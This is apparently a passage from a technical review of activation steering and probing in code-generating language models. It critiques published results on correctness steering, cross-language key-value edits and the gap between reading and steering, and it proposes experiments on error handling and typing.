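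The scores look different next to those of a predictor that always gives the same answer, which follow from the pass rate of 29.9%:

| Prediction | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if the answer never varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incorrect** | 70.3% | 98.5% | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| **Correct** | 36.2% | 82.8% | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The error detector that seems reliable labels almost everything incorrect and does no better than a constant answer. The feature that looks weaker adds slightly more. A fairer measure is the probability that a feature ranks a random pair of one correct and one incorrect case in the right order. This was about 0.6 for both features, where chance is 0.5. The activations therefore contain some information about the coming result, but these features capture little of it. The asymmetry between correct and incorrect code may come from the F1 score.

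#### Steering towards correct programs

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng chose the feature with the largest difference in how often it was active before correct versus incorrect programs. That difference was only 22 percentage points. Adding the feature's direction fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. In one case, a function that had returned a count of zero for every character counted them correctly after steering.

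The percentages match a test set of 272 incorrect and 116 correct programs. With those counts, steering would have fixed 11 programs and broken 17, lowering the pass rate from 29.9% to about 28.4%. Tahimic and Cheng recommend steering only when another feature predicts an error, but the predictor they propose labels nearly every case incorrect.

They report that the corrections are statistically significant, but the baseline is zero corrections, which is too low, as it was for type prediction. In a separate experiment, removing an unrelated feature's direction from the model fixed 5.5% of the incorrect programs, more than steering towards correctness did. This shows that an arbitrary disturbance can also fix a few programs, although it is not a matched control because the two interventions differ.

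Correctness steering has worked better when combined with security steering. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) uses a separate vector for each property and reports that correctness improved by 7.5% on average.

#### What the removal test shows

Tahimic and Cheng also removed the steering feature's direction permanently. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and d̂ is the direction rescaled to length 1, they replaced W with

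W′ = W − d̂d̂ᵀW

This is ablation applied to the model's weights, so no layer can write anything along the direction. It broke 83.62% of the programs that had been correct, while removing the unrelated direction broke 18.97%. If the test set contained 116 correct programs, these percentages correspond to 97 and 22 programs.

The difference is large, but the outputs after removal matter more than the count. The model wrote comments or nothing at all in place of working functions. This fits Tahimic and Cheng's conclusion that the direction is necessary for generating code, but it doesn't show that the direction represents correctness. Any direction the model needs in order to start writing Python would also appear necessary in this experiment, because an output with no code fails every test.

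The feature's other effects fit a role in starting or formatting code. Its direction mainly raises the scores of spaces, tabs and comments. Steering with it also increased the model's attention to the tests by 14.6 percentage points. In Tahimic and Cheng's example prompt, the function's name appears only in the tests, so a model that didn't attend to them could write a good algorithm under the wrong name and fail the tests.

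A stricter analysis would count only outputs that still contain a complete function with the right name. If removing the direction made many more of these fail than removing a control direction, the case that the direction represents correctness would be much stronger. The control should be a direction that the model uses on the same prompts, since removing one it hardly uses will do little damage.

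### Writing code that handles failure

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have steered a model towards or away from exception handling. The nearest work, *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026), steers models towards secure code in general and finds that they represent subconcepts such as improper input validation.

Another way to control error handling is to train a model for it. *Style2Code* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a program's style with 34 measurements, including whether it contains a try/except block and how specific its exception handling is. The method turns these measurements into an extra input and fine-tunes a model to follow it. This could teach the model to add handlers on request, but it would not show that the original model already had a direction for them.

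There is some evidence that a model can be good at writing working code without being good at handling failure. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) examines 450 scripts that language models wrote for construction safety tasks. GPT-4o mini was among the best at writing scripts that ran without crashing, but only 3.3% of its scripts included basic error handling, compared with 21.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are older models, and a script that runs may still give wrong results, but a vector that makes programs run more reliably need not add any error handlers.

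### The three notions on the five tests

For fault detection, sufficiency means that the steered model responds to a program as if the program contained a fault, for example by predicting an error message. This differs slightly from what sufficiency means for the other two notions.

| Notion | Readable | Sufficient | Necessary | Selective | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault detection** | Yes, though accuracy depends on the data | In individual examples from Claude 3 Sonnet | Not shown | Not shown | Partly; the feature covers several languages, but correctness directions transfer poorly |
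| **Correct generation** | Weakly, before the model writes the program | Weakly; steering with one feature breaks more programs than it fixes | Not shown; removal stops the model writing code | Not shown | Partly, from the base version of Gemma 2 2B to its chat version |
| **Failure handling** | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

### A proposed test of error handling

The experiment below is a proposal for filling in the last row. It needs pairs of functions that do the same thing on valid inputs but differ in whether they handle failure. Here is a function that reads a network port number from a file, first without a handler:

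```python
def load_port(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return int(f.read())
```

The second version uses a default port if the file is missing:

```python
def load_port(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return int(f.read())
    except FileNotFoundError:
        return 8080
```

Each prompt would contain two complete functions, followed by the first line of a third, unrelated function. Both complete functions would handle failure in half of the prompts, and neither would in the matching prompts. The steering vector would be the difference in mean activations between the two sets, taken at the end of the third function's first line. The model has not yet begun the function body there, so the activation could indicate whether the model is about to write a handler.

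Functions with handlers are also longer and more deeply indented. A further set of prompts should therefore replace each handler with an unrelated block of similar size, such as one that logs the file's name. If a vector computed from these prompts added just as many handlers, the original vector would probably represent longer or more elaborate code.

#### Measuring the result

The researcher would add the vector on new prompts that describe a function's normal behaviour without mentioning failure, and compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length. A parser could count try/except blocks in the syntax tree, as Zhang and colleagues do. It should also count other ways of handling failure, such as statements that raise an exception and the conditions that guard them, which *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) includes.

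Counting handlers is not enough, because a handler can be useless or harmful. Ordinary unit tests would check that the function still works on valid inputs. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) warns that a defensive check that rejects a valid case is a new bug. Further tests would inject faults, for example by deleting the file or filling it with text. The table gives the results for `load_port` with different handlers that each return 8080.

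| Exception caught | File contains "80" | File is missing | File contains "abc" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handler | 80 | FileNotFoundError | ValueError |
| `KeyError` | 80 | FileNotFoundError | ValueError |
| `FileNotFoundError` | 80 | 8080 | ValueError |
| `Exception` | 80 | 8080 | 8080 |

Counting try/except blocks doesn't distinguish between the three handlers. But the handler for `KeyError` never runs in these tests, and the one for `Exception` hides that the file is corrupt. If the function should use the default only when the file is missing, `FileNotFoundError` is the right exception to catch. Some prompts should state such requirements so that the tests can check for the exact response.

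#### Interpreting the result

If the vector adds many try blocks but the programs survive few additional injected faults, it represents the syntax of exception handling at best. If the programs survive many more faults and still work on valid inputs, the vector is sufficient for useful handling. The researcher should then test whether the same vector generalizes to Go by counting how often the model checks `err`.

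To test necessity, the researcher would ablate the direction on prompts that explicitly ask for error handling. Only programs that still work on valid inputs should count, or the result could have the same flaw as the removal test on Gemma 2. To test readability, the researcher would check that the projection at the end of the first line predicts whether the unsteered model will write a handler. This requires prompts on which the model writes handlers reasonably often, since a rate like GPT-4o mini's 3.3% would leave very few positive examples.

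Raising and catching exceptions may need separate vectors. Both are part of error handling, but a function that raises ValueError for a negative age reports a problem, while a caller that catches the exception responds to it. The experiment could compute a vector for each behaviour and test whether adding that vector also increases the other behaviour. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect a single direction for error handling.

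## Whether language, typing and error handling can be changed separately

A program's language limits what its typing and error handling can look like. For example, a researcher who finds an error-handling vector in Python will want to test it in Go, but Go has no try/except blocks. Researchers cannot vary each of the three properties freely while holding the others fixed, so the properties are not causally separable across all languages.

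In Rust, `read_age` could look like this:

```rust
fn read_age(text: &str) -> Result<i64, std::num::ParseIntError> {
    text.parse::<i64>()
}
```

A `Result` contains either a value or an error, and the caller has to unpack it before using the age. This ties error handling to typing as well as to language, because the possibility of failure is part of the return type.

Haskell is always statically typed, meaning the compiler works out every type before the program runs. It can usually do this without annotations, so programmers can choose whether to write them.

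| Language | Can a function leave out its parameter types? | Usual way to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Yes | Raise an exception |
| TypeScript | Only if the compiler's check for missing types is off | Throw an exception |
| Go | No | Return an error value |
| Rust | No | Return a `Result` |
| Haskell | Yes, because the compiler infers them | Return a value that may hold an error |

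In all five languages, a program can handle a failure or leave it unhandled. A Go programmer can write `age, _ := strconv.Atoi(text)`, which discards the error, and a Rust programmer can call `unwrap()`, which stops the program if there is an error. So failure handling in general might be separable from language, even though try/except blocks are not.

### Adding a Python vector to a Go prompt

If a researcher computed a vector from Python prompts with and without exception handlers, and added it while a model wrote a Go function, the output would help show what the vector represents.

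| Output | What the vector probably represents |
|---|---|
| Go with a `try` block, which does not compile | The syntax of exception handling |
| Python instead of Go | The language, at least in part |
| Go that checks an error it would otherwise discard | A concern with failure that both languages share |
| Go that replaces a failed result with a default value | The particular response in the Python examples |

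The last two outcomes differ because Go functions often pass an error on to their caller, whereas the Python handler in `load_port` returned a default port. Either outcome would be visible only on prompts where the model often discards errors, because the vector would change little if the model already checked every error.

The activations offer a more direct test. If language and failure handling make separate contributions, the difference between code with and without handling should be the same in both languages:

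h̄(Python, handled) − h̄(Python, unhandled) = h̄(Go, handled) − h̄(Go, unhandled)

where h̄ is the mean activation over prompts of each kind. The researcher can measure all four averages and compare the two sides.

The same test is impossible for parameter types, because no Go function has untyped parameters. That leaves three averages, for untyped Python, typed Python and typed Go. One vector for typing and one for language can always fit these three averages exactly, whatever the model has learned. Python and TypeScript would be a better pair, because both allow untyped parameters, as long as TypeScript's check for missing types is off.

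### Languages as bundles of features

Switching languages changes much more than typing and error handling. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (Yun, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 programming languages by 21 features. One feature is how a language defines variables, including whether its types are static or dynamic, and another is exception handling. The rest include loops, imports, classes and data structures.

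GPT-4o wrote 100 short programs for each feature in each language, with matching functionality across languages. An embedding model turned each of the 39,900 programs into a single vector. For each language, Yun and colleagues averaged the vectors for each feature and combined the 21 averages into one vector. They then grouped the languages by the similarity of these vectors.

The study found six families of languages, and three different embedding models produced similar groupings. Neither typing nor error handling determines the families. C, C++, Java and Swift form one family, although C has no exceptions. Another contains Go, Rust, JavaScript, Dart, Kotlin and PHP. Some of these are statically typed and others dynamically typed, and some return errors while others throw exceptions.

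Go had the highest average similarity to the other languages, at 0.39, and Haskell the lowest, at 0.17. The stated formula, ½ + ½cos, cannot produce these values directly, because its average over all pairs of 19 vectors is at least 0.47. Yun and colleagues presumably rescaled the values, so the order of the languages is more informative than the numbers.

Embedding models process finished programs, so the families are not evidence about how a model represents the code it is about to write. But the same data could be used to test whether a language is a single offset. Subtracting Python's vector from Go's for each feature would give 21 differences, which should be nearly parallel if one language vector is enough. The differences for exception handling and variable definition would show whether those two features are unusual.

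*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) also reports that neurons specialised for particular programming languages reflect the relationships between those languages. Kargaran and colleagues could not isolate neurons specific to languages that were closely aligned with several others.

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) examined individual constructs instead of whole languages, 58 from Python and 57 from Rust. For each one, Wilam looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B that were active whenever the construct occurred but not when its keyword appeared in a string, comment or variable name. Seven constructs had close counterparts in the other language. The Python and Rust versions shared neurons for all seven in DeepSeek and for six in Qwen.

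In Qwen, nine keywords from Rust's system of types and traits also shared many neurons with each other. (A trait is a set of functions that a type promises to provide.) On average, a pair of these keywords had 53.5% of their combined neurons in common, compared with 11.2% for random groups. A vector from Python to Rust may therefore have to add a group of typing constructs, some of which Python lacks. Removing these constructs from the vector to make it more selective could make the Rust code worse.

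### Separate parts for dependent properties

There is a theoretical reason to expect a model to represent language, typing and error handling separately, even though they depend on each other. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of representing several hidden variables. A joint representation encodes every combination of their values, while a factored representation encodes each variable in its own part of the activation space, which takes far fewer dimensions.

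Researchers trained small transformers on artificial data from five hidden processes with three dimensions each. A joint representation would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored one only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained models' activations. When the researchers made the processes depend on each other in a way that no factored representation could capture, the models still learned a factored representation first and added dimensions only later in training, as accurate prediction required them.

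A factored representation loses the dependence between language and typing, as an invented example shows. Half of a model's training programs are in Python and half are in Go. Half of the Python programs and all of the Go programs have types, so 75% of programs are typed overall. A representation that treats language and typing as independent would multiply the share of Go programs (50%) by the share of untyped programs (25%), implying that 12.5% of programs are untyped Go, when there are none.

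| Program | True share | Share if language and typing were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Typed Python | 25% | 37.5% |
| Untyped Python | 25% | 12.5% |
| Typed Go | 50% | 37.5% |
| Untyped Go | 0 | 12.5% |

This error disappears once the model has identified the language. If the program is certainly in Go, it is certainly typed, and the model can store these two facts separately without losing information.

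Steering can bring the problem back by creating combinations that never occur in the training data. If a prompt contains untyped Python and a researcher changes only the language part of the activation to Go, the activation represents untyped Go. The model might then add the missing types, continue in Python or write invalid code, and the theory does not predict which.

### An additive model of programs

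Christensen and colleagues tested whether language models have such separate parts for code. In the experiments described in the section on programming languages, they edited the keys and values a model had stored at the final tokens of a prompt. The underlying theory concerns three properties of the requested program: the function f it computes, its language λ, and its implementation strategy s. Strategy here means the choice between recursion, in which a function calls itself, and iteration, in which it repeats a step, and does not include typing or error handling.

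If Z is the whole block of stored keys and values, the model is

Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)

where Z₀ is common to all tasks. Subtracting the blocks for two Rust prompts, one for the product of a number's digits and one for their sum, cancels everything except the function:

Z(product, Rust, s) − Z(sum, Rust, s) ≈ Z_F(product) − Z_F(sum)

The right side no longer contains a Rust term, so adding the difference to a Java prompt for the sum should produce a Java program for the product. To estimate this edit, the researchers averaged such differences over all languages except the one they would test. For a language edit, they averaged over all functions except the one they would test.

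#### Finding models that store the task

The method works only if the final tokens contain enough information about the task. Christensen and colleagues checked this for 26 instruction-tuned models on 31 tasks in each of ten languages, 310 combinations in all. Each model processed the full prompt and then had to write the program without access to the task description. Three of the tasks were invented, so a model could not have memorised their solutions.

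The best coding models still solved many of the tasks. Most of them also limit how far back some of their layers can attend, or carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. The researchers chose the three that did best, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B, along with RWKV7-13.3B, a recurrent model that keeps information about earlier text only in a fixed-size state.

This selection favours the theory, as the paper acknowledges. In Mistral-Small-3.2, the same edits largely failed. When the model could still access the description, the edits were too weak to override it, and when the model couldn't, its programs became much worse. A model like this may still represent function and language separately, but not at the final tokens.

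#### Three tests

The researchers used the edits in three increasingly demanding ways. The table uses the digit product in Java as the target.

| Test | Original prompt | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Transport** | Digit sum in Java | From sum to product |
| **Installation** | Unspecified function in Java | From unspecified to product |
| **Composition** | Unspecified function in an unspecified language | From unspecified to product, plus from unspecified to Java |

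Composition is the most informative of these. The prompt contains neither the function nor the language. The function edit comes only from prompts for other languages, and the language edit only from prompts for other functions. None of those source prompts asks for the digit product in Java, so a correct program is hard to explain unless the two contributions add up.

A program again had to pass all six unit tests. With four functions and nine target languages, each condition had 36 trials, and conditions that involved strategy had 72.

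Function edits, like language edits, generally recovered most of the effect of edits from the same context. Combining function and language edits still worked well, but combining both with strategy edits was much harder. Strategy edits alone could switch programs between recursion and iteration. With 36 trials, a 50% success rate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the tests can establish only large differences between conditions.

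The edits did not have comparable effects in Pythia-6.9b, so they do not work in every language model. Random edits and edits towards the wrong function are better controls for judging the theory, because they are made in the same capable model.

#### How well the edits transfer

The four functions in these tests are closely related: the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares, and how many of them are even. The main tests used identical wording for the prompts. When Christensen and colleagues varied it, most edits still worked, but less often. The drop was especially noticeable for edits from the same language or function, and averaging over several wordings seemed to help.

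Another experiment changed function, language and wording at once. It used modifiers, such as squaring or doubling a function's result. For example, an edit for "square the result" might come from prompts about digit products and maximums in several languages, then be tested on whether it turns a digit sum into its square in a language that none of those prompts mentioned.

| Model | Correct programs out of 160 | Success rate |
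|---|---|---|
| RWKV7-13.3B | 111 | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 | 44% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 | 30% |

None of the controls, which included random edits and edits for the wrong modifier, produced a correct program, so the edits do carry information about the modifier. However, two of the four models failed more often than they succeeded. Many failed edits still had an effect. In RWKV, 48 of the 49 incorrect programs visibly contained the modifier, which suggests that the edit introduced the operation but the model put it in the wrong place or wrote it incorrectly.

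In Gemma-4-31B, an edit for squaring derived from the digit sum alone also worked on the product and the maximum, but only at intermediate strengths. When the researchers moved gradually from one function to another, the programs switched abruptly, and fewer were valid near the switch. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the edits work locally, not as a uniform shift across all functions.

#### What averaging can lose

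In a related experiment, a model processed a program in one language. The researchers copied the information stored at the final tokens into a prompt that lacked the program and asked for it in another language. In each of the four models, this produced a correct program in 93–100% of cases, counting only those where the original model could already write the program without looking back at the example.

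Averaging the copies over several languages worked 76 times out of 80 for ordinary functions, but it could fail for invented ones such as kanex, which adds 1 to every digit before summing them. In Gemma-4-31B, copies from a single kanex program succeeded in 42 of 50 cases. The average instead produced a plain digit sum in all ten target languages, keeping the part that all the programs shared with a familiar function but losing the unusual step.

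A difference in means for error handling could lose information in the same way. Averaging over handlers that return a default, retry or report the error might leave only their shared syntax, or a general tendency to respond to failure.

The copies also help show what the models store. When Gemma-4-31B had access to an example in the requested language, it reproduced the program exactly in 39 of 40 cases. With only the copied information, it wrote 32 correct programs, none identical to the example. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the stored information is neither a prompt summary nor a copy of the program. The RWKV results don't fit this conclusion, because RWKV reproduced 35 of the 40 examples exactly from its copied state. A representation that supports translation into other languages can therefore also contain the original program in detail.

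### A toy transformer

To find out how such representations could arise, Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences. Each sequence had one of three functions, which determined its pattern of symbols, and one of eight languages, which determined the tokens for those symbols. For example, one function repeatedly produced two random digits and then their sum modulo 3, with occasional mistakes. In 80% of cases, a symbol appeared as a token shared by all the languages. In the rest, it appeared as a token specific to the sequence's language.

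Some of the transformers could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, while others used dense attention over the entire sequence. Both kinds came within 0.001 nats per token of the lowest possible loss.

The researchers ended each prompt with four blank tokens, blocked access to everything before them, and edited the keys and values at the blanks. The composition test succeeded in 99% of trials with this limited window and in 9% with dense attention.

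Nothing in training required the dense model to store the function at the blanks, because it could always attend to the earlier tokens. When that access was blocked, it succeeded only 8% of the time, even with the correct prompt and no edit. The 9% result therefore shows that the function was missing from the edited positions, but not that the model had no reusable representation of it.

This is a plausible explanation for the results of the 26-model screen, since many of the successful models also limit access to earlier text. But those models also differ in age, training and ability, so the limited access may not be the cause. For code models, the toy result means that two models can predict programs equally well while only one of them has a separable representation at a given token.

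### Haskell-flavoured Java

The additive model assumes that a strategy contributes the same vector in every language, but one experiment shows a case where this assumption fails. Researchers asked a Gemma model for a Java program and added a strategy edit for iteration derived only from Haskell. The model produced valid Java, but the program's approach resembled Haskell.

Here are two ways to sum a number's digits in Java, first with a loop and then with a reduction, which combines a series of values into one:

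```java
int sum = 0;
while (n > 0) {
    sum += n % 10;
    n /= 10;
}
return sum;
```

```java
return String.valueOf(n).chars()
    .map(c -> c - '0')
    .reduce(0, Integer::sum);
```

When the prompt requested iteration in words, the model wrote a loop. With the Haskell edit, it used a reduction. Haskell has no built-in loop statement, so programmers often use a fold, which is similar to a reduction. In another example from Gemma-4-31B, an iteration edit from Haskell led to a Java function that calls itself and passes along a running total, which is recursion by the usual definition.

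Christensen and colleagues account for this by adding a correction that depends on both strategy and language:

Z_S(s, λ) ≈ Z_S(s) + δZ_S(s, λ)

With this term, the edit from recursion to iteration that comes from Haskell is

[Z_S(iteration) − Z_S(recursion)] + [δZ_S(iteration, Haskell) − δZ_S(recursion, Haskell)]

The first bracket is what all languages share, and the second is a correction specific to Haskell. The experimenter adds both to the Java prompt. Averaging over several languages shrinks the Haskell correction but does not add the one for Java. This fits the finding that strategy edits worked better when they came from the same context as the test prompt.

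The smaller the correction, the more useful the additive model. If the correction were zero, one edit would work in every language. If it were as large as the shared part, each language would need its own edit, and the equation would fit the data only because δZ_S can take any value. The Haskell examples come from languages that differ greatly, and many strategy edits between other languages had the same result as a request in words. The correction for exception handling could be much larger, since Go has no try blocks.

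### From additive structure to a single direction

The results support additive structure for function and language in a few capable models. This resembles the subspace version of the hypothesis, in which differences between matched pairs are parallel, but the structure here is in a block of keys and values from many layers and tokens. A researcher could write the block as one long list of numbers and call each edit a direction in that space, but could not use that direction to determine where in the residual stream to add a single steering vector, or whether one would be enough.

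Christensen and colleagues say that the separation need not hold at every layer. When they compared activations for 20 functions in all ten languages, the function accounted for more of the variance than the language in the middle layers, but less in earlier and later ones. A vector for language may therefore work best at a different layer from a vector for what the program does.

#### Extending the tests to typing and error handling

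The same method could test failure handling. A researcher could estimate an edit from requests for functions with and without failure handling in Java, JavaScript and Ruby, then apply it when the model is given a Go prompt that does not mention failure. The researcher could estimate a second edit from Rust, Haskell and OCaml, which, like Go, let functions return errors as values. If both edits make Go programs handle injected faults equally well, the correction term is small. If only the second edit works, the model represents at least two kinds of failure handling.

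Such an experiment would first have to check that the final tokens store the relevant request. Christensen and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B prompts with up to ten added instructions, including requests for particular variable names and comments. The shared ending had to be longer when there were more instructions, and the model tended to attend back to those that mattered little to the computation instead of storing them. A request for type annotations might well be one of these, because annotations don't change what a Python program computes. An edit at the final tokens could then fail even if the model represents annotations clearly elsewhere.

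Typing can also be tested in fewer languages, because only three of the ten in these experiments, Python, OCaml and Haskell, give programmers a real choice about whether to annotate a function's parameters. A researcher could estimate an annotation edit from two of them and test it on the third, repeating this until each language has been tested. Success in all three would be good evidence that the use of annotations can change separately from the language. It would not show the same for typing discipline, because OCaml and Haskell are statically typed even without annotations.

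## Why a property that can be read may resist steering

Probes can read the types of variables in code, but steering along a probe's direction might not change the program the model writes. The probe works if two groups of prompts produce different activations, even when the rest of the model doesn't respond to changes along that direction.

To make this exact, let F(h) be the log-odds that the output has some property when the activation at a given layer and token is h. For a small steering strength,

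F(h + αv) − F(h) ≈ α g(h)·v

where g(h) is the gradient of F, the direction in which a small push raises the log-odds fastest. A probe's weights w depend on the activations and their labels, not on g(h). The probe can therefore separate the two groups perfectly even if g(h)·w is zero. The gradient also changes with h, so a vector that works on one prompt can fail on another.

Most experiments on this gap use medical messages, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic or encyclopedia articles. For code, they supply predictions more than results.

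### Information that later layers do not use

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared reading and steering on medical triage, not code. They gave language models 400 patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on its activations scored a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time (its AUROC).

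Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents internally and what it outputs. But they calculate the gap by subtracting a detection rate from a ranking probability, which are different quantities. The keyword search that scored the model's answers also missed many valid warnings, and a refined version raised the measured detection rate from 45% to 73%.

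The probe's performance may also come partly from an irrelevant clue, the source of each case. A physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half are real patient messages, including 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that only distinguished the two sources would have an AUROC of about 83%. Later layers would be unlikely to use such a clue for triage.

The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards. One method used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which an experimenter can set by hand. The other methods intervened on Qwen, for example through a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector.

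| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts, Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features of a sparse autoencoder, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering vector with α = 1, Qwen | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random vector with α = 1, Qwen | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Steering vector with α = 10, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

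The 17 corrections in Steerling-8B might have looked like partial success without the random controls. The steering vector did better at higher strengths. At α = 5, it corrected ten more hazards than it lost, while a random vector lost six more than it corrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at α = 10.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change to the autoencoder's features. The change may also have been too small to matter, since the researchers set only 20 features, while an average of 1,455 were active on each token.

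The researchers did not steer along the probe's direction, so these results don't show that it fails to steer the model. Their steering vector was the difference in means between hazards that Qwen detected and hazards that it missed, and its cosine similarity with the direction from harmless to hazardous cases was only 0.50. The comparison also leaves out the harmless cases, and a vector that made the model report hazards more often in all cases would correct missed hazards too.

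A probe for error handling could rely on a similar clue, such as the deeper indentation of functions with handlers. Steering along its direction might then produce more deeply nested code, or no change, while adding no more handlers than a random vector of the same length. Researchers can check for this before steering by testing the probe on long functions without handlers and short functions with them. Gorgone and Carcassi used misleading variable names to run the same kind of check for types.

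A single random vector is a weak control because its effect may be unusually large or small. With 19 random vectors, a computed vector with no special effect would beat all of them only 5% of the time. The outputs also need to be sorted by whether they contain code, compile and pass their tests, to avoid the flaw in the removal test on Gemma 2.

### Vectors that mix several differences

A steering vector computed as a difference in means can poorly represent the individual changes it averages. Suppose that adding an error handler changes the activation by (2, 1) for one function and by (2, −1) for another. The mean change is (2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each change. If the changes were (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean would point in the same direction, but its cosine similarity with each change would be only 0.32. Most of each change would then be perpendicular to the steering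 vector.

Braun measured this agreement on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose pairs agreed more closely, and for those whose positive and negative examples were further apart along the vector. Braun also computed vectors from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same behaviours, so the choice of behaviour seems to matter more than the wording of the prompts.

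Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets, again in natural language. They defined steerability as the slope of a line relating the steering strength to the model's preference for the desired answer. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / [Tr(Σ⁺) + Tr(Σ⁻)]

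where μ is the difference in means, and each trace adds up the variances of all coordinates within one group. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance. After the researchers controlled for the dataset or the layer, the correlation was still 0.74.

Part of this correlation may come from the length of μ. A longer μ has a higher SNR and, unless the researcher rescales it, also gives a larger push at each strength. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the agreement between pairs, which does not depend on the length of μ, predicted steerability almost as well.

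Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the SNR detects by generating artificial activations with a known direction v₀ for the property and other directions as noise. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between μ and v₀. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of active noise directions and almost zero with how much the directions overlapped. A low SNR is therefore a useful warning that the vector may be a bad estimate. But the simulation assumes that a true direction exists, so it can't show that one exists for error handling.

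#### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that a better estimate would not remove the problem, because the same vector meets different surroundings in every prompt. For a given prompt, let r be the current activation and r_c an activation that leads to a fluent output with the target concept. Their difference is the prompt's *axis*:

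v_d = r_c − r = Σ αᵢaᵢ

Here, each aᵢ is the direction of one concept, and the directions may overlap. Each concept's contribution to v_d has a part along v_d and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must sum to zero, because v_d has no component perpendicular to itself.

A steering vector estimated from many prompts rarely matches the axis of any single prompt. Gao and colleagues describe the mismatch in the *normal plane*, which is perpendicular to the axis. One side of this plane represents the perpendicular part of the target concept, and the other represents the main perpendicular part of the remaining concepts. The regions where the target concept appears at a low steering strength are called *sensitive sectors*, and the steering vector falls in them when it leans towards that concept. If it leans towards competing concepts instead, the target concept appears only at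 a higher strength or not at all.

According to the theory, the axis helps to predict the size of the mismatch but not whether it falls in a sensitive sector. A space can contain more concepts than dimensions, so different combinations of concepts can produce the same axis. For example, suppose (1, 0) represents longer code, (0, 1) deeper nesting and (0.6, 0.8) failure handling. A difference of (0.6, 0.8) could then mean failure handling, or a mixture of length and nesting without it.

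The researchers tested 100 concepts from AxBench, drawn from text, code and mathematics, on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, and used a language model to judge the outputs. Shrinking the part of the steering vector perpendicular to a prompt's axis kept outputs coherent for longer, but the target concept also appeared later. The gain in coherence is expected, since a shorter vector changes the activations less. The delay suggests that the perpendicular part had helped to produce the concept.

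Another test was whether prompts with similar axes need similar steering strengths for the same concept. The correlation was −0.034, which fits the prediction that sensitive sectors are unpredictable, but errors by the judge could hide a real relationship. The theorem rules out predicting the outcome from the axis and the steering vector alone, so other information in the activation might still predict it.

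An averaged steering vector might add error handlers to functions that read files but not to functions that parse numbers. Computing the vector separately from two random halves of the prompts would help identify the cause. If the two vectors differ, the estimate is noisy and more prompts should improve it. If they agree but the individual pairs don't, more prompts will only give a more precise average of dissimilar changes, and it would be better to compute a separate vector for each kind of failure.

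### Methods that find different directions

A probe, a difference in means and direct optimisation can produce three different vectors from the same model. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) compares them on an arithmetic puzzle, not code. The player combines six given numbers to reach a target, using each at most once. The researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters to write out its search, including the points where it abandons an attempt and returns to an earlier position.

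This lets them label both *reachability*, whether the current numbers can still produce the target, and *final-answer correctness*, whether the model eventually writes a correct expression. Code has a similar distinction between compiling so far and passing the tests.

It is hard to judge by eye whether a target number is still reachable. Nwadike and colleagues give an example with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425. They treat the move 6 × 75 = 450 as a dead end, but the target is still reachable because 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) = 425. They describe the labels in their data as exact, so the mistake probably affects only this example.

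The probes for final-answer correctness did better than chance early in the search and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by its end. For steering, the researchers computed difference-in-means vectors and trained a third set of vectors to make correct final answers more likely. In the residual stream, these trained vectors were almost as far from the plane containing the probe and difference-in-means directions as random vectors would be.

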